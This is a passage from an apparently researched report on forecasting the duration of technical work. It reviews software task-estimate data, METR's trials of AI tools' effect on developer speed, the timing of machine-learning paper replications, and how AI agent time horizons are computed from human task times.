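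Jones and Cullum found some sign of shared error at SiP. For a given estimate, their fitted model multiplies the expected time by between 0.6 and 1.5 depending on the project, so an hour's estimate on one project could mean 2.5 times as much work as on another. Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose another mechanism, in which a fault in one part of a system spreads to the parts that depend on it. They simulated 5,000 projects, each with 300 components. About half the components had no connections, while one had 75. In each run a random component overran, and every component downstream of it overran by the same amount. The resulting project costs had a power-law tail. This shows that dependencies could produce such a tail, but it is not strong evidence that they do in real projects, because the researchers chose the network and let a single component overrun by up to 280 times its cost.

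A blocker can delay many tasks at once, however well the team estimated them. Marin's loss spikes, for example, held up a whole training run and every task that needed the finished model.

Forgotten work also causes overruns. If planners list 100 tasks and overlook 30 of similar size, the project will run 30% over even if every estimate is perfect. Task records cannot show this, because the team opens a new ticket for each missing task it discovers, with a new estimate that may well be accurate. At SiP, developers estimated 89% of tasks on the day they started them, long after anyone would have had to estimate the whole project. Jørgensen recommends checklists of commonly forgotten activities, though these work only for activities that someone has met before.

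Some work also grows after the estimate, because the client changes the request or because the job was always larger than it looked. Netcompany's developers revised the estimates for 45% of changes, and the changes they revised most often had generally started with small estimates. Even after the revisions, 35% of changes exceeded whatever estimate was current at the time. Those excess hours came to 7,602, or 14.4% of all the hours logged. (The thesis converts them to 317 working days, which is right only for 24-hour days. At eight hours a day they come to 950.)

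### What the records leave out

The 8,252 finished SiP tasks exclude 1,848 that were still in development and 166 that the company had cancelled. If all 2,014 excluded tasks had been underestimated, the share of underestimates would rise from 30% to 44%. If none had come within a factor of two of its estimate, the share that did would drop from about 68% to 55%. These are worst cases, since developers sometimes finished a task without closing it, and clients could drop a request for their own reasons.

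When a client asked for something large, SiP recorded a placeholder with a rough estimate. If the client wanted to go ahead, the team usually replaced the placeholder with smaller tasks, estimated those, and cancelled the original. Because the analysis excluded cancelled tasks, it left out these early estimates of large, poorly understood jobs, which are the closest thing in the dataset to estimates for blockers.

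The project data probably look better than they should because some projects are missing. Flyvbjerg and colleagues left out projects that organisations had terminated, since few organisations keep final figures for them. Of the 367 firms they approached, 29 agreed to share data, and those may have been the better-run ones. Data on research projects would presumably omit more of the bad cases, since teams often give up on blockers.

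Teams can also change the work to fit the estimate. Cullum says that SiP never missed a release deadline, but that some releases were light on functionality and developers worked overtime to finish tasks they had underestimated. The deadline record alone would therefore overstate how accurate SiP's estimates were. Overtime also keeps elapsed time close to plan when tasks take more hours of work than estimated.

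An overestimate can also go unnoticed if people use up the time they have. Jørgensen mentions this effect, Parkinson's law, as a drawback of estimating too high. If the effect were strong, many tasks would take exactly as long as estimated and few would take less. About a third of tasks took less time than estimated at both SiP and Netcompany, so developers did not always fill the time. The effect may still explain some of SiP's exact matches, but rounding would look the same in the data.

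### Experts and formal models

Researchers have spent decades building formal models to replace developers' judgment. A typical model computes effort as a × size^b × an adjustment factor, where a and b are estimated from past projects and the adjustment reflects things like complexity and the team's skill. In many other fields, simple statistical models predict at least as well as experts. The psychologist Paul Meehl showed this for clinical predictions in 1954, and later reviews mostly supported his finding.

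Software is an exception so far, since experts were more accurate on average than models in 10 of the 16 studies in Jørgensen's 2007 review. Experts did better when the model had not been calibrated to the company using it, or when they knew something important that the model left out, such as that a developer had recently solved a nearly identical problem. How much effort a program of a given size takes also varies between companies and changes with technology, so a formula based on old projects goes out of date. Someone also has to guess the program's size before using the model.

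Ten out of sixteen is a narrow lead, and the comparison somewhat favors the experts, who usually had more information. Four of the studies also tested combinations of expert and model estimates, which did about as well as the best single method. Jørgensen advises companies to combine expert estimates with a simple model built from their own data, and to average the estimates of several people working independently.

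Estimates also depend on which experts a company asks. In an experiment at a Norwegian web development company, Moløkken-Østvold found that project managers and developers gave more optimistic and less realistic estimates than sales managers and user analysts did. Group discussion reduced the optimism. Technical knowledge may lead people to think about how they would do the work, much as the Waterloo students thought about their plans. The experiment covered a single company, so it is only weak evidence that researchers should ask someone outside the project.

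Blockers are hard for both models and experts to estimate. A model needs a measure of size, which a problem with an unknown cause does not have, and an expert's advantage comes largely from having seen similar problems. But the team can always observe how much time it has already spent. Pluutus tested whether this could give early warning of an overrun at Netcompany, and a rule that flagged any task at 75% of its estimate did nearly as well as a trained statistical model. Such warnings would have been useful there, since teams made 47% of their revised estimates only after passing the old ones, partly because clients had to approve the extra hours. On a blocker, the same rule could prompt a team to reconsider its approach, but it would not predict how many more attempts the team needs.

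## Developers forecasting their own speed with AI tools

A developer who uses AI has to predict both how long a task will take and how much time the AI will save. Someone who predicts task times well may still misjudge the saving. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. The tools have improved so much since then that this result is out of date, but the trial is still useful because it recorded what developers expected, what they believed afterwards and how long the work took.

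### The early-2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. This prevented developers from saving AI for the easy tasks, which would have made it look more useful than it was.

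The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and were allowed to use AI on 136 of them. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR also described the experiment to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts of the result.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
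|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured change runs from +2% to +39%. None of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. Unlike the Waterloo observers, who were more cautious than the students doing the work, the outsiders here were more optimistic than the developers. The outsiders may have been thinking of earlier trials, in which developers worked 21–56% faster with AI. Those trials used small, self-contained exercises, so they were a poor reference class for expert developers working in huge codebases they knew well.

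Errors in the hours developers reported don't explain the slowdown. On tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the reported hours.

A repeat of the trial might still have come out very differently. *Modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a LessWrong forum post, estimates that a repeat with the same tools could plausibly find anything from a 55% decrease in completion time to a 193% increase, if the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The range is a reason for caution about generalising, but it isn't a measurement, because its figures for variation come from those other fields.

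### Predicting the time and predicting the saving

The developers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. The correlation between their forecasts and actual times was 0.59 when AI was not allowed and 0.64 when it was. METR had asked them to split jobs into pieces of two hours or less where possible. This probably lowered both correlations, since tasks of similar length are harder to rank.

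A correlation does not reveal bias, but the paper has enough information to estimate it. Becker and colleagues give the average forecasts. The average actual times follow roughly from the two-hour overall average and the raw gap between the groups, which was 34%. (The gap is wider than 19% because the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, which the 19% takes into account.)

| | AI not allowed | AI allowed |
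|---|---|---|
| Average forecast, in minutes | 106 | 87 |
| Average actual time, in minutes | about 101 | about 135 |
| Actual ÷ forecast | about 0.95 | about 1.56 |

Without AI, the developers finished slightly ahead of their forecasts on average. This fits the records of other short tasks, which don't generally overrun. Nearly all the bias was on the tasks with AI. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that tasks took about 56% longer than developers expected, but that figure applies only to the tasks with AI.

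A mistaken belief about AI affects every AI-assisted estimate in a project, so it can produce large overruns. If a team cuts 100 sound estimates by 24% because it expects AI to save time, but AI adds 19%, the project will take about 57% longer than estimated.

The trial offers little direct evidence about technical blockers because the tasks were short and the developers already knew the code. The developers also deliberately dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard. Those 11 are censored observations and probably the closest thing in the trial to blockers.

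### Why experience did not correct the error

Each developer worked for about 30 hours during the trial, yet their average estimate of the time AI saves only fell from 24% to 20%. One reason is that a developer does each task once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long the other way would have taken.

Comparing different tasks doesn't help much either, because task times vary so much. The width of METR's confidence interval implies that, even after allowing for the forecasts, actual times had a σ of about 0.6, close to the 0.7 for short tasks at SiP. If a developer did eight tasks with AI and seven without, about the average in the trial, and kept perfect records, a true slowdown of 19% could easily be measured as anything from a 36% saving to a 122% slowdown, so the developer could not tell even whether AI helps or hurts.

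Developers may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. But another developer noticed no difference in effort, and METR did not reach a conclusion on this explanation.

The recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the changes away and wrote the code by hand.

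METR lists the developers' optimism as a likely cause of the slowdown. AI was optional on the tasks that allowed it, so developers who realised it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Other likely causes were the size of the codebases, the unreliability of the AI, and how much undocumented knowledge the developers had of their projects.

The difficulty of judging time saved also affects surveys. For *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026), METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt that the effect is so large. In the 2025 trial, developers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overstated their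 gains by the same factor, the range would fall to roughly 0.9 to 1.3. This is only a rough check, because the bias may have changed and the survey asked about value rather than speed.

How much AI speeds up work can differ from how much it raises the work's value, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR separates AI's effects on the tasks people did before, the tasks they do now, and the value of their work. Suppose an interactive chart takes a researcher an hour to build with AI and would have taken two days by hand. If the researcher would never have built it by hand, AI has not saved two days, and the chart may be worth much less than two days of work.

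### The follow-up study

METR began a larger study in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, but warned that the data were unreliable.

| | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
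|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR (2026) estimates that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI. It describes this as "a speedup of -18%", which would literally mean a slowdown, but the minus sign refers to the change in time. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, responded to posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. METR had said that it could not get reliable results, and both of the new intervals include zero.

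The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that developers never submit. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would then save 15% of the total time. If the developer holds back those three tasks, the study will find no saving.

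Other problems made the data harder to interpret. One developer completed none of the tasks the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Some said that the quality of their finished work depended on whether they had used AI. Developers running AI agents, which can work alone for long stretches, often switched to an unrelated task while they waited, which made it hard to say how many hours each task had taken. Effort is much less well defined, and so harder to record, when a person supervises several agents than when they do one task at a time.

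METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because participants said so in conversation. It described its own data as only very weak evidence for the size of the change. It thought AI probably saved more time than it had estimated, because developers had held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

### Whether developers can tell where AI will help

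METR's argument that its estimates were too low holds only if developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up. If they were guessing, the tasks they held back would have been no different from the others, and leaving them out would not have biased the result.

In the 2025 trial, Becker and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much time each developer had expected AI to save. The larger the expected saving, the smaller the slowdown, and there was no slowdown on tasks with an expected saving of a third or more. This suggests that developers had some idea of where AI would help, even though they misjudged how much. The trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups.

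A reanalysis of METR's public data from the follow-up study supports the same conclusion. AI cut the time spent by about 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. This evidence is weak because the analyst reported no margin of error and chose the one-hour cutoff after seeing that it gave a larger difference than the alternatives. The cutoff also favours long tasks, since AI can't shorten a 40-minute task by an hour, so task length may explain part of the difference.

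Developers' expectations are therefore more useful for deciding where to try AI than for setting a schedule. One participant in the follow-up study described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. AI probably did help a lot on those tasks. But the developer never did them by hand, so the 20 hours is a guess, and the tenfold speed-up may be greatly exaggerated.

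### Giving everyone the same task

One of METR's proposed solutions was to stop letting participants choose their own tasks. It tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives a trained model further training on chosen examples. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

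A fixed task removes several of the problems that spoiled the follow-up study. Participants cannot hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Everyone does the same task, so researchers do not need forecasts to adjust for differences in difficulty. The script's running time measures everyone's result in the same way, so nobody gets credit for finishing sooner by doing worse work. Everyone in the pilot also had a capable AI model, so nobody had to agree to work without one.

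The pilot compares two models, so the 1.8 is not the speed-up over a person working alone. The ratio also depends on how quickly progress slows on this task. If the last few hours add little improvement, a slightly better model can reach the same score hours sooner. Participants could also check their progress at any point by timing the script. A team facing a blocker with an unknown cause often has no such measure, as the Marin team found when an apparent fix for its loss spikes worked for a while and then failed.

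The measured effect of AI tools on speed depends heavily on the task. An earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot also gave everyone the same job, building a simple web server, and found that developers using AI were 56% faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* contrasts this result with METR's slowdown. Becker and colleagues considered the web server unrepresentative of most software work and suspected that the model had seen many similar programs in training.

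Using many tasks would help. Another LessWrong post, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a set of 50 tasks that people with AI could finish in about an hour each, and estimates that testing each new model would cost around $10,000. Researchers would time people doing the tasks with AI, but would only estimate how long the same tasks would take without it. For example, the post estimates that a basic JavaScript interpreter would take 80 hours of unaided work. If the real figure is 40, the measured speed-up will be twice the true one. Comparisons between models would still hold, because the same error would affect every model tested on that task.

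## Replicating machine-learning papers

Replicating a machine-learning paper means rebuilding its method and trying to get the same results. This is close to clearing a technical blocker, because the hard part is often finding out why a version that looks right does not work. Someone has already reported the result, so the remaining work is filling in details that the paper left out, finding bugs and waiting for slow experiments. Original research has all of these problems, and its goal may also be impossible, so replication times are probably easier to predict.

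### One replication with a forecast

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (Rahtz, 2018) describes replicating a paper by OpenAI and DeepMind. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. In the replicated paper, the rewards came from a second network, the reward predictor, which learned from people's preferences between pairs of video clips. Rahtz's code repository, *learning from human preferences*, lists three milestones: moving a dot to the middle of a square, playing Pong, and keeping alongside other cars in the driving game Enduro.

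Rahtz expected the side project to take about 3 months, which was supposed to be a pessimistic estimate. It took about 8, an overrun ratio of 2.7. Rahtz suggests doubling such estimates in future, but doubling this one would have given only 6 months.

Much of the delay came from other things in Rahtz's life, which added calendar time but no working hours. The stages also took more hours than planned. Getting the system to work in even a supposedly simple environment took four times as long as writing the first version. Someone who predicted the coding time perfectly and allowed the same amount for debugging would have budgeted only 40% of the hours the two stages needed.

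One bug delayed the project for a couple of months. Rahtz had forgotten to rescale the images going into the reward predictor, but the predictor's accuracy looked fine, so nothing indicated the cause until a change worked better than it should have. Another bug went unnoticed for several months because its only symptom was a small, gradual drop in speed.

Training runs could take 10 hours, so testing ideas one after another took about a day each. Rahtz made faster progress after switching to fewer runs and more thought, sometimes spending several days on a hypothesis before testing it. Results were also noisy, and settings that had seemed reliable worked in only one of three repeat runs. If the true success rate was one in three, all three repeats would fail about 30% of the time, making a working version look broken.

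A single case cannot show how late replications usually run. With the distribution assumed earlier for the ten-day blocker, about one task in eight would take at least 2.7 times its estimate, so even a forecaster with little bias would sometimes miss by this much. People may also be more likely to write about projects that surprised them. The log is better evidence of where the time goes. In ordinary programming, Rahtz could usually get unstuck within a couple of days, but on this project getting unstuck could take weeks.

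*Reinforcement Learning with OpenAI's Spinning Up*, a second account, shows that another person's record can be a better guide to hours of work than to elapsed time. The learner had heard of someone who spent six full-time weeks, or about 240 hours, reading and implementing key papers. The learner's own work took 360 hours over six months, 1.5 times the hours and more than four times the elapsed time. The six-week figure was not a formal forecast, and the learner expected a full-time job to slow the work. Half of the six months also went on prerequisites.

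### Raff's 255 attempts

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the largest record of replication attempts by one person. Between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement methods from 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. An attempt generally counted as a success if the new code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims, with some leeway for claims about speed. Raff replicated 162 of the papers (63.5%). The longest successful effort took 4.5 years, with interruptions.

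Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were significantly related to successful replication. Papers were more likely to be replicated if they had more tables or specified their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. They were less likely to be replicated if they had more equations per page or leaned towards theory. Raff never managed to replicate a paper that needed a computing cluster. Whether the authors had released their code made no significant difference, though Raff did not use that code. The year of the attempt made no significant difference either, so several years of practice did not noticeably raise the success rate.

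Readability had the strongest relationship with successful replication. All 45 papers rated "Excellent" were replicated, compared with 56% of the rest. But Raff defined readability by how many times a paper needed reading before the implementation was essentially complete, from one for "Excellent" to six or more for "Low". The rating therefore partly records how the work went, and a forecaster could not fully know it at the start.

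Help from the original authors may have mattered a great deal. Raff contacted the authors of 50 papers with questions:

| | Papers | Replicated |
|---|---|---|
| Authors replied | 26 | 22 (85%) |
| Authors did not reply | 24 | 1 (4%) |
| Authors not contacted | 205 | 139 (68%) |

The obvious explanation is that the replies supplied missing details. Raff also suggests that a reply may have motivated the replicator, and authors who answer email may write clearer papers. If the missing details explain most of the gap, the time needed to clear such a blocker depends heavily on whether someone else answers a question, which a replicator can hardly predict from the technical work.

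Raff did not record why attempts failed, but he recalls unclear notation, missing steps, equations given without their derivatives, and small unstated details that made a big difference. He rarely suspected that the results were false. This evidence comes from one person, who chose papers out of interest and was not an expert in every topic, so another replicator might find different papers hard.

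### How long the replications took

A follow-up study, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020), gives the elapsed time for 90 of the 162 successful replications. The start dates came from software for organising papers, and the end dates from the history of the code. The median was 53.5 days and the mean was 218.8.

A mean four times the median implies a very long tail. If the times were log-normal, σ would be about 1.7, compared with about 0.7 for the errors in software developers' task estimates. Raff's σ measures how much the times varied between papers, not forecast error, since there were no forecasts to compare them with. Knowing only the median would still help little, because someone who predicted 53.5 days for every paper would be off by more than a factor of five on about a third of them.

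These figures also leave out the failures. If the 72 successes without dates took about as long as the 90 with dates, and every failed attempt would have needed more than 200 days to succeed, the median for all 255 attempts would be about 200 days, nearly four times the median for successes alone.

### How a survival model uses failed attempts

A failed attempt is a censored observation, and a survival model uses it for as long as the attempt lasted. The simplest method, called Kaplan–Meier, works through the record in order of time. Take five replication attempts, of which three succeed, on days 10, 30 and 50, and two end without success, on days 20 and 80:

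| Day | What happened | Open just before | Share finished that day | Estimated chance of still being open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Success | 5 | 1/5 | 80% |
| 20 | Abandoned | 4 | – | 80% |
| 30 | Success | 3 | 1/3 | 53% |
| 50 | Success | 2 | 1/2 | 27% |
| 80 | Abandoned | 1 | – | 27% |

At each success, the analyst multiplies the previous chance that an attempt is still open by the share of open attempts that did not finish. On day 30, for example, the chance falls to 80% × 2/3 = 53%. The attempt abandoned on day 20 counts as open on day 10 and then drops out of the calculation. The estimated median is 50 days, when the chance of still being open first falls below half. Discarding the two failures would give a median of 30 days.

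The share finished that day is a rough version of the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a task finishes now, given that it has not finished yet. Raff used a Cox model, which relates this rate to the features of each paper:

hazard at time t = baseline hazard at time t × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature, such as the number of equations per page, and each β is its fitted weight. Whenever Raff finished a paper, the fitting procedure compared that paper's features with those of all the papers still open. The probability that an open paper is the next to be finished is its exponential term divided by the sum of those terms for every open paper. The baseline hazard cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so Raff could fit the weights without knowing the baseline hazard.

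Nobody had recorded how long Raff worked on the 93 failures. The study assumed 218.8 days for each, the mean for the successes, reasoning that a failed paper had probably taken longer than a successful one. Using the median of 53.5 days instead gave similar results. The study had to leave out the 72 successes without dates, so failures make up 51% of its data but were 36% of the original attempts.

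Papers with "Excellent" readability had a hazard rate 4.46 times the baseline, and those with "Low" readability had a rate 0.27 times the baseline. Raff describes the first figure as a 4.46-fold reduction in replication time, but this holds only if the baseline hazard is constant. If the baseline hazard falls over time, the same ratio implies a larger difference in replication time.

Given two papers, a more flexible version of the model correctly picked the one Raff would finish first about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is impressive for a record with so many gaps, but 80% is probably too optimistic for a real prediction. The inputs included readability and algorithm difficulty, which for finished papers was based on the number of lines of code written. A forecaster who had not yet started would have to guess both. A planner also could not use the ranking to work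 out how many weeks to allow for either paper.

### Whether long-stuck work is nearly done

A team that has been stuck for months may feel that it must be close. Whether it is depends on how the hazard rate changes:

- A rising hazard means the end is getting more likely. If a bug has ten equally likely causes and the team rules out one a day, the chance of finding it is 10% on the first day and 50% on the ninth.
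- A constant hazard means that the time already spent says nothing about the time left.
- A falling hazard means that the longer a task has been open, the longer it will probably stay open.

The average weekly chance of clearing a blocker can fall even if no single blocker gets harder. Suppose half of a lab's blockers have a 10% chance of being cleared each week and the other half have a 1% chance. The average starts at 5.5% and falls to about 2.2% after 20 weeks. By then about 87% of the remaining blockers are the hard kind, so lasting 20 weeks is evidence that a blocker was hard from the start.

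The Cox model leaves out the baseline hazard, so Raff's fitted weights do not show which pattern applied. The assumed times for the failures would also distort any estimate of that hazard. All 93 failures drop out on day 218.8, and every paper still open after that is one that Raff eventually replicated. The data would therefore suggest that every replication lasting more than seven months eventually succeeds.

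The mean and median of the successful times give a rough idea instead, if the times were log-normal:

| Days already spent | Median further days needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54 |
| 100 | about 150 |
| 365 | about 330 |

On these assumptions, work that had been stuck for a long time was usually not close to done. The table is also optimistic, since it covers only papers that Raff eventually replicated. Direct evidence about a particular blocker should still count for more than the table. A team that has checked nearly every possible cause on a short, complete list has good reason to expect to finish soon, unlike a team that keeps adding to its list.

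### PaperBench and its human baseline

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) measures partial progress, whereas Raff counted each paper as a success or a failure. In the benchmark, AI agents try to replicate 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine-learning conference without using the authors' code. Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to break each paper into a tree of requirements, 8,316 in total. Each requirement concerns whether the code is correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper's. The submitted code is rerun on a fresh machine, and the replication score is the weighted share of requirements the submission meets. A language model grades the submissions because a human expert would need tens of hours per paper.

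The benchmark removes one cause of delay that Raff described. Each paper comes with clarifications from its authors, so participants do not have to write to them and risk getting no reply.

Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. They collected three attempts at each of four papers and matched participants to the papers they felt most confident about. Participants worked part-time over four weeks and could use AI assistants. After the first week, only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued.

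On the three papers with 48 hours of work, people's best attempts averaged 41.4%. The fourth attempt ended at 24 hours. OpenAI's o1 model scored 26.6% on the same three papers. It led at first but mostly stopped improving after an hour, and people overtook it after about a day. Starace and colleagues note that people with enough time also overtook agents in RE-Bench, an earlier set of research-engineering tasks.

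The 41.4% is probably higher than a typical researcher would achieve, because it comes from the best of three attempts. The 48 hours is less than the elapsed time but more than the time participants spent working, because it includes time when their machines ran experiments unattended.

The human attempts are all censored, so they show only that a full replication takes more than 48 hours. This agrees with the paper's statement that each replication takes an expert at least several days. Dividing 48 hours by the 41.4% score gives about 116 hours, but this estimate may be wrong because progress was uneven and the remaining requirements may be harder. A perfect score may not be a sensible finishing point, since Starace and colleagues do not expect even the original authors' code to get one.

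### AI agents in 2026

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best AI score across all 20 papers in the main 2025 experiment, at 21.0%, and agents have improved a great deal since. Researchers still use the benchmark, but *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts the cost of one full evaluation at about $832 under its grading setup, which limits repeated runs. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small agent (27 billion parameters) specifically to replicate papers. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks kept out of its training, so training on replication seems to help even though every paper is different.

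Agents reproduce far more papers when they start with more of the original material. *RECLAIM* (2026) sorted machine-learning papers by what their authors had released. Its strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and trained weights. It reproduced 27% of those without weights, where it had to train the model first, and 12% of those without code. The three groups contain different papers, so the missing material may not explain the whole drop. Stronger models exist, so 12% is not an upper limit for agents.

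Two benchmarks from late 2026 show how much the success rate depends on the test. In FrontierCS 2, researchers at UC Berkeley deleted the key contribution from the code of 48 computer science papers but kept everything it depends on. An agent then had five hours to write a replacement that beat the original. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 58% of the papers and GPT-6 Astra on 46%.

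GPT-6 Astra did much worse on PaperBenchX, which requires a complete replication. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026) that the model fully replicated 13 of 93 papers (13.98%) and that no other system tested did better. The outlet's examples come from physics, where a number can match the published one even though the simulation behind it is wrong. A forecast of replication time therefore has to specify how much checking a finished replication requires.

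### The missing forecasts

The main gap in this evidence is that most of these studies did not record how long anyone expected the work to take. Rahtz gave both a forecast and an outcome, but for only one project. Raff recorded success or failure for 255 papers and elapsed times for 90, with no forecasts. Raff also admits to having "woefully underestimated" how long the survival study itself would take, but gives no figures. PaperBench tracked its participants' hours, but its published results do not include any predictions.

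Without forecasts, nobody can calculate an overrun ratio or check whether prediction intervals were wide enough. The wide spread in Raff's times and the high failure rate do not prove that replicators predict badly. Replicators might be able to tell the quick papers from the slow ones in advance, and they might have given many of the papers that failed a poor chance from the start.

The records can still serve as a reference class. Someone replicating a paper without the authors' code could start with Raff's success rate of about 64% and median of 54 days for successful attempts, then adjust for the paper and the hours available each week.

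Collecting better data would be slow but not complicated. Raff proposes that communal replication projects record the time spent and the replicators' experience, and estimates that 125 people working under the conditions of the original study would spend a total of a thousand years on the work. Asking each replicator to predict a median time and a 90% interval before starting would add only a few minutes per paper. The projects would also need to log the hours spent on abandoned papers, so that analysts would not have to assume those hours as Raff did.

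## Task lengths in AI benchmarks, estimated and measured

Designers of benchmarks for AI agents often estimate how long a task would take a skilled person without timing anyone on it. METR uses human completion times to calculate an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which the agent succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. In November 2026 the best agents had a horizon of about a working week, and horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR has timed people on most of its short tasks but has only estimated the times for most of its long ones, so errors in those estimates could change how fast AI appears to be improving.

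### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using about 170 tasks. Most of the longer ones came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and 66 were single steps that take less than a minute, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script.

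METR hired professionals with about five years of experience to do the tasks and used their timed attempts as human baselines. The baselines include more than 800 attempts and took 2,529 hours. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at the single-step tasks, but only 286 of 558 at the longer ones.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. Attempts of 4 and 9 hours give a length of 6 hours, compared with an ordinary average of 6.5. One very slow attempt affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average, and if times are log-normal, the geometric mean estimates the median. In a later note on the method's limits, METR estimates that using ordinary averages would increase task lengths by about 25%.

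That 25% gives a rough idea of how much people's times differ. If the times are log-normal, it implies a σ of about 0.67, close to the 0.7 for SiP's task estimates. Even a forecaster who knew the median time for a task would be wrong by more than a factor of two for about 30% of the people who finished it.

Kwa and colleagues used a different rule for RE-Bench, because its participants worked for a fixed time and received a score for how far they got. All seven tasks were assigned a length of eight hours, and an agent passed if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. The eight hours is therefore a definition rather than a measurement of how long the tasks take. People score lower on harder tasks, but the assigned length stays the same.

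Each agent attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

- p is the agent's chance of completing the task.
- t is the task's length in human time.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

The fit finds the h and β that best match each agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which agents succeed 80% of the time was about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have these chances:

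| Human time for the task | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

The time horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In the 2025 paper, horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days).

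### Tasks too long to time

Kwa and colleagues reported measured human times for 148 of 169 tasks, and researchers estimated the other 21. As agents improved, METR needed harder tasks, and the balance shifted toward estimates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, only 5 of which had measured human times.

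*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 task lengths (about 66) are expert estimates, used because METR had no usable measurement. Based on the two counts combined, METR relied on estimates for about 84% of the tasks of eight hours or more and about 20% of the shorter ones.

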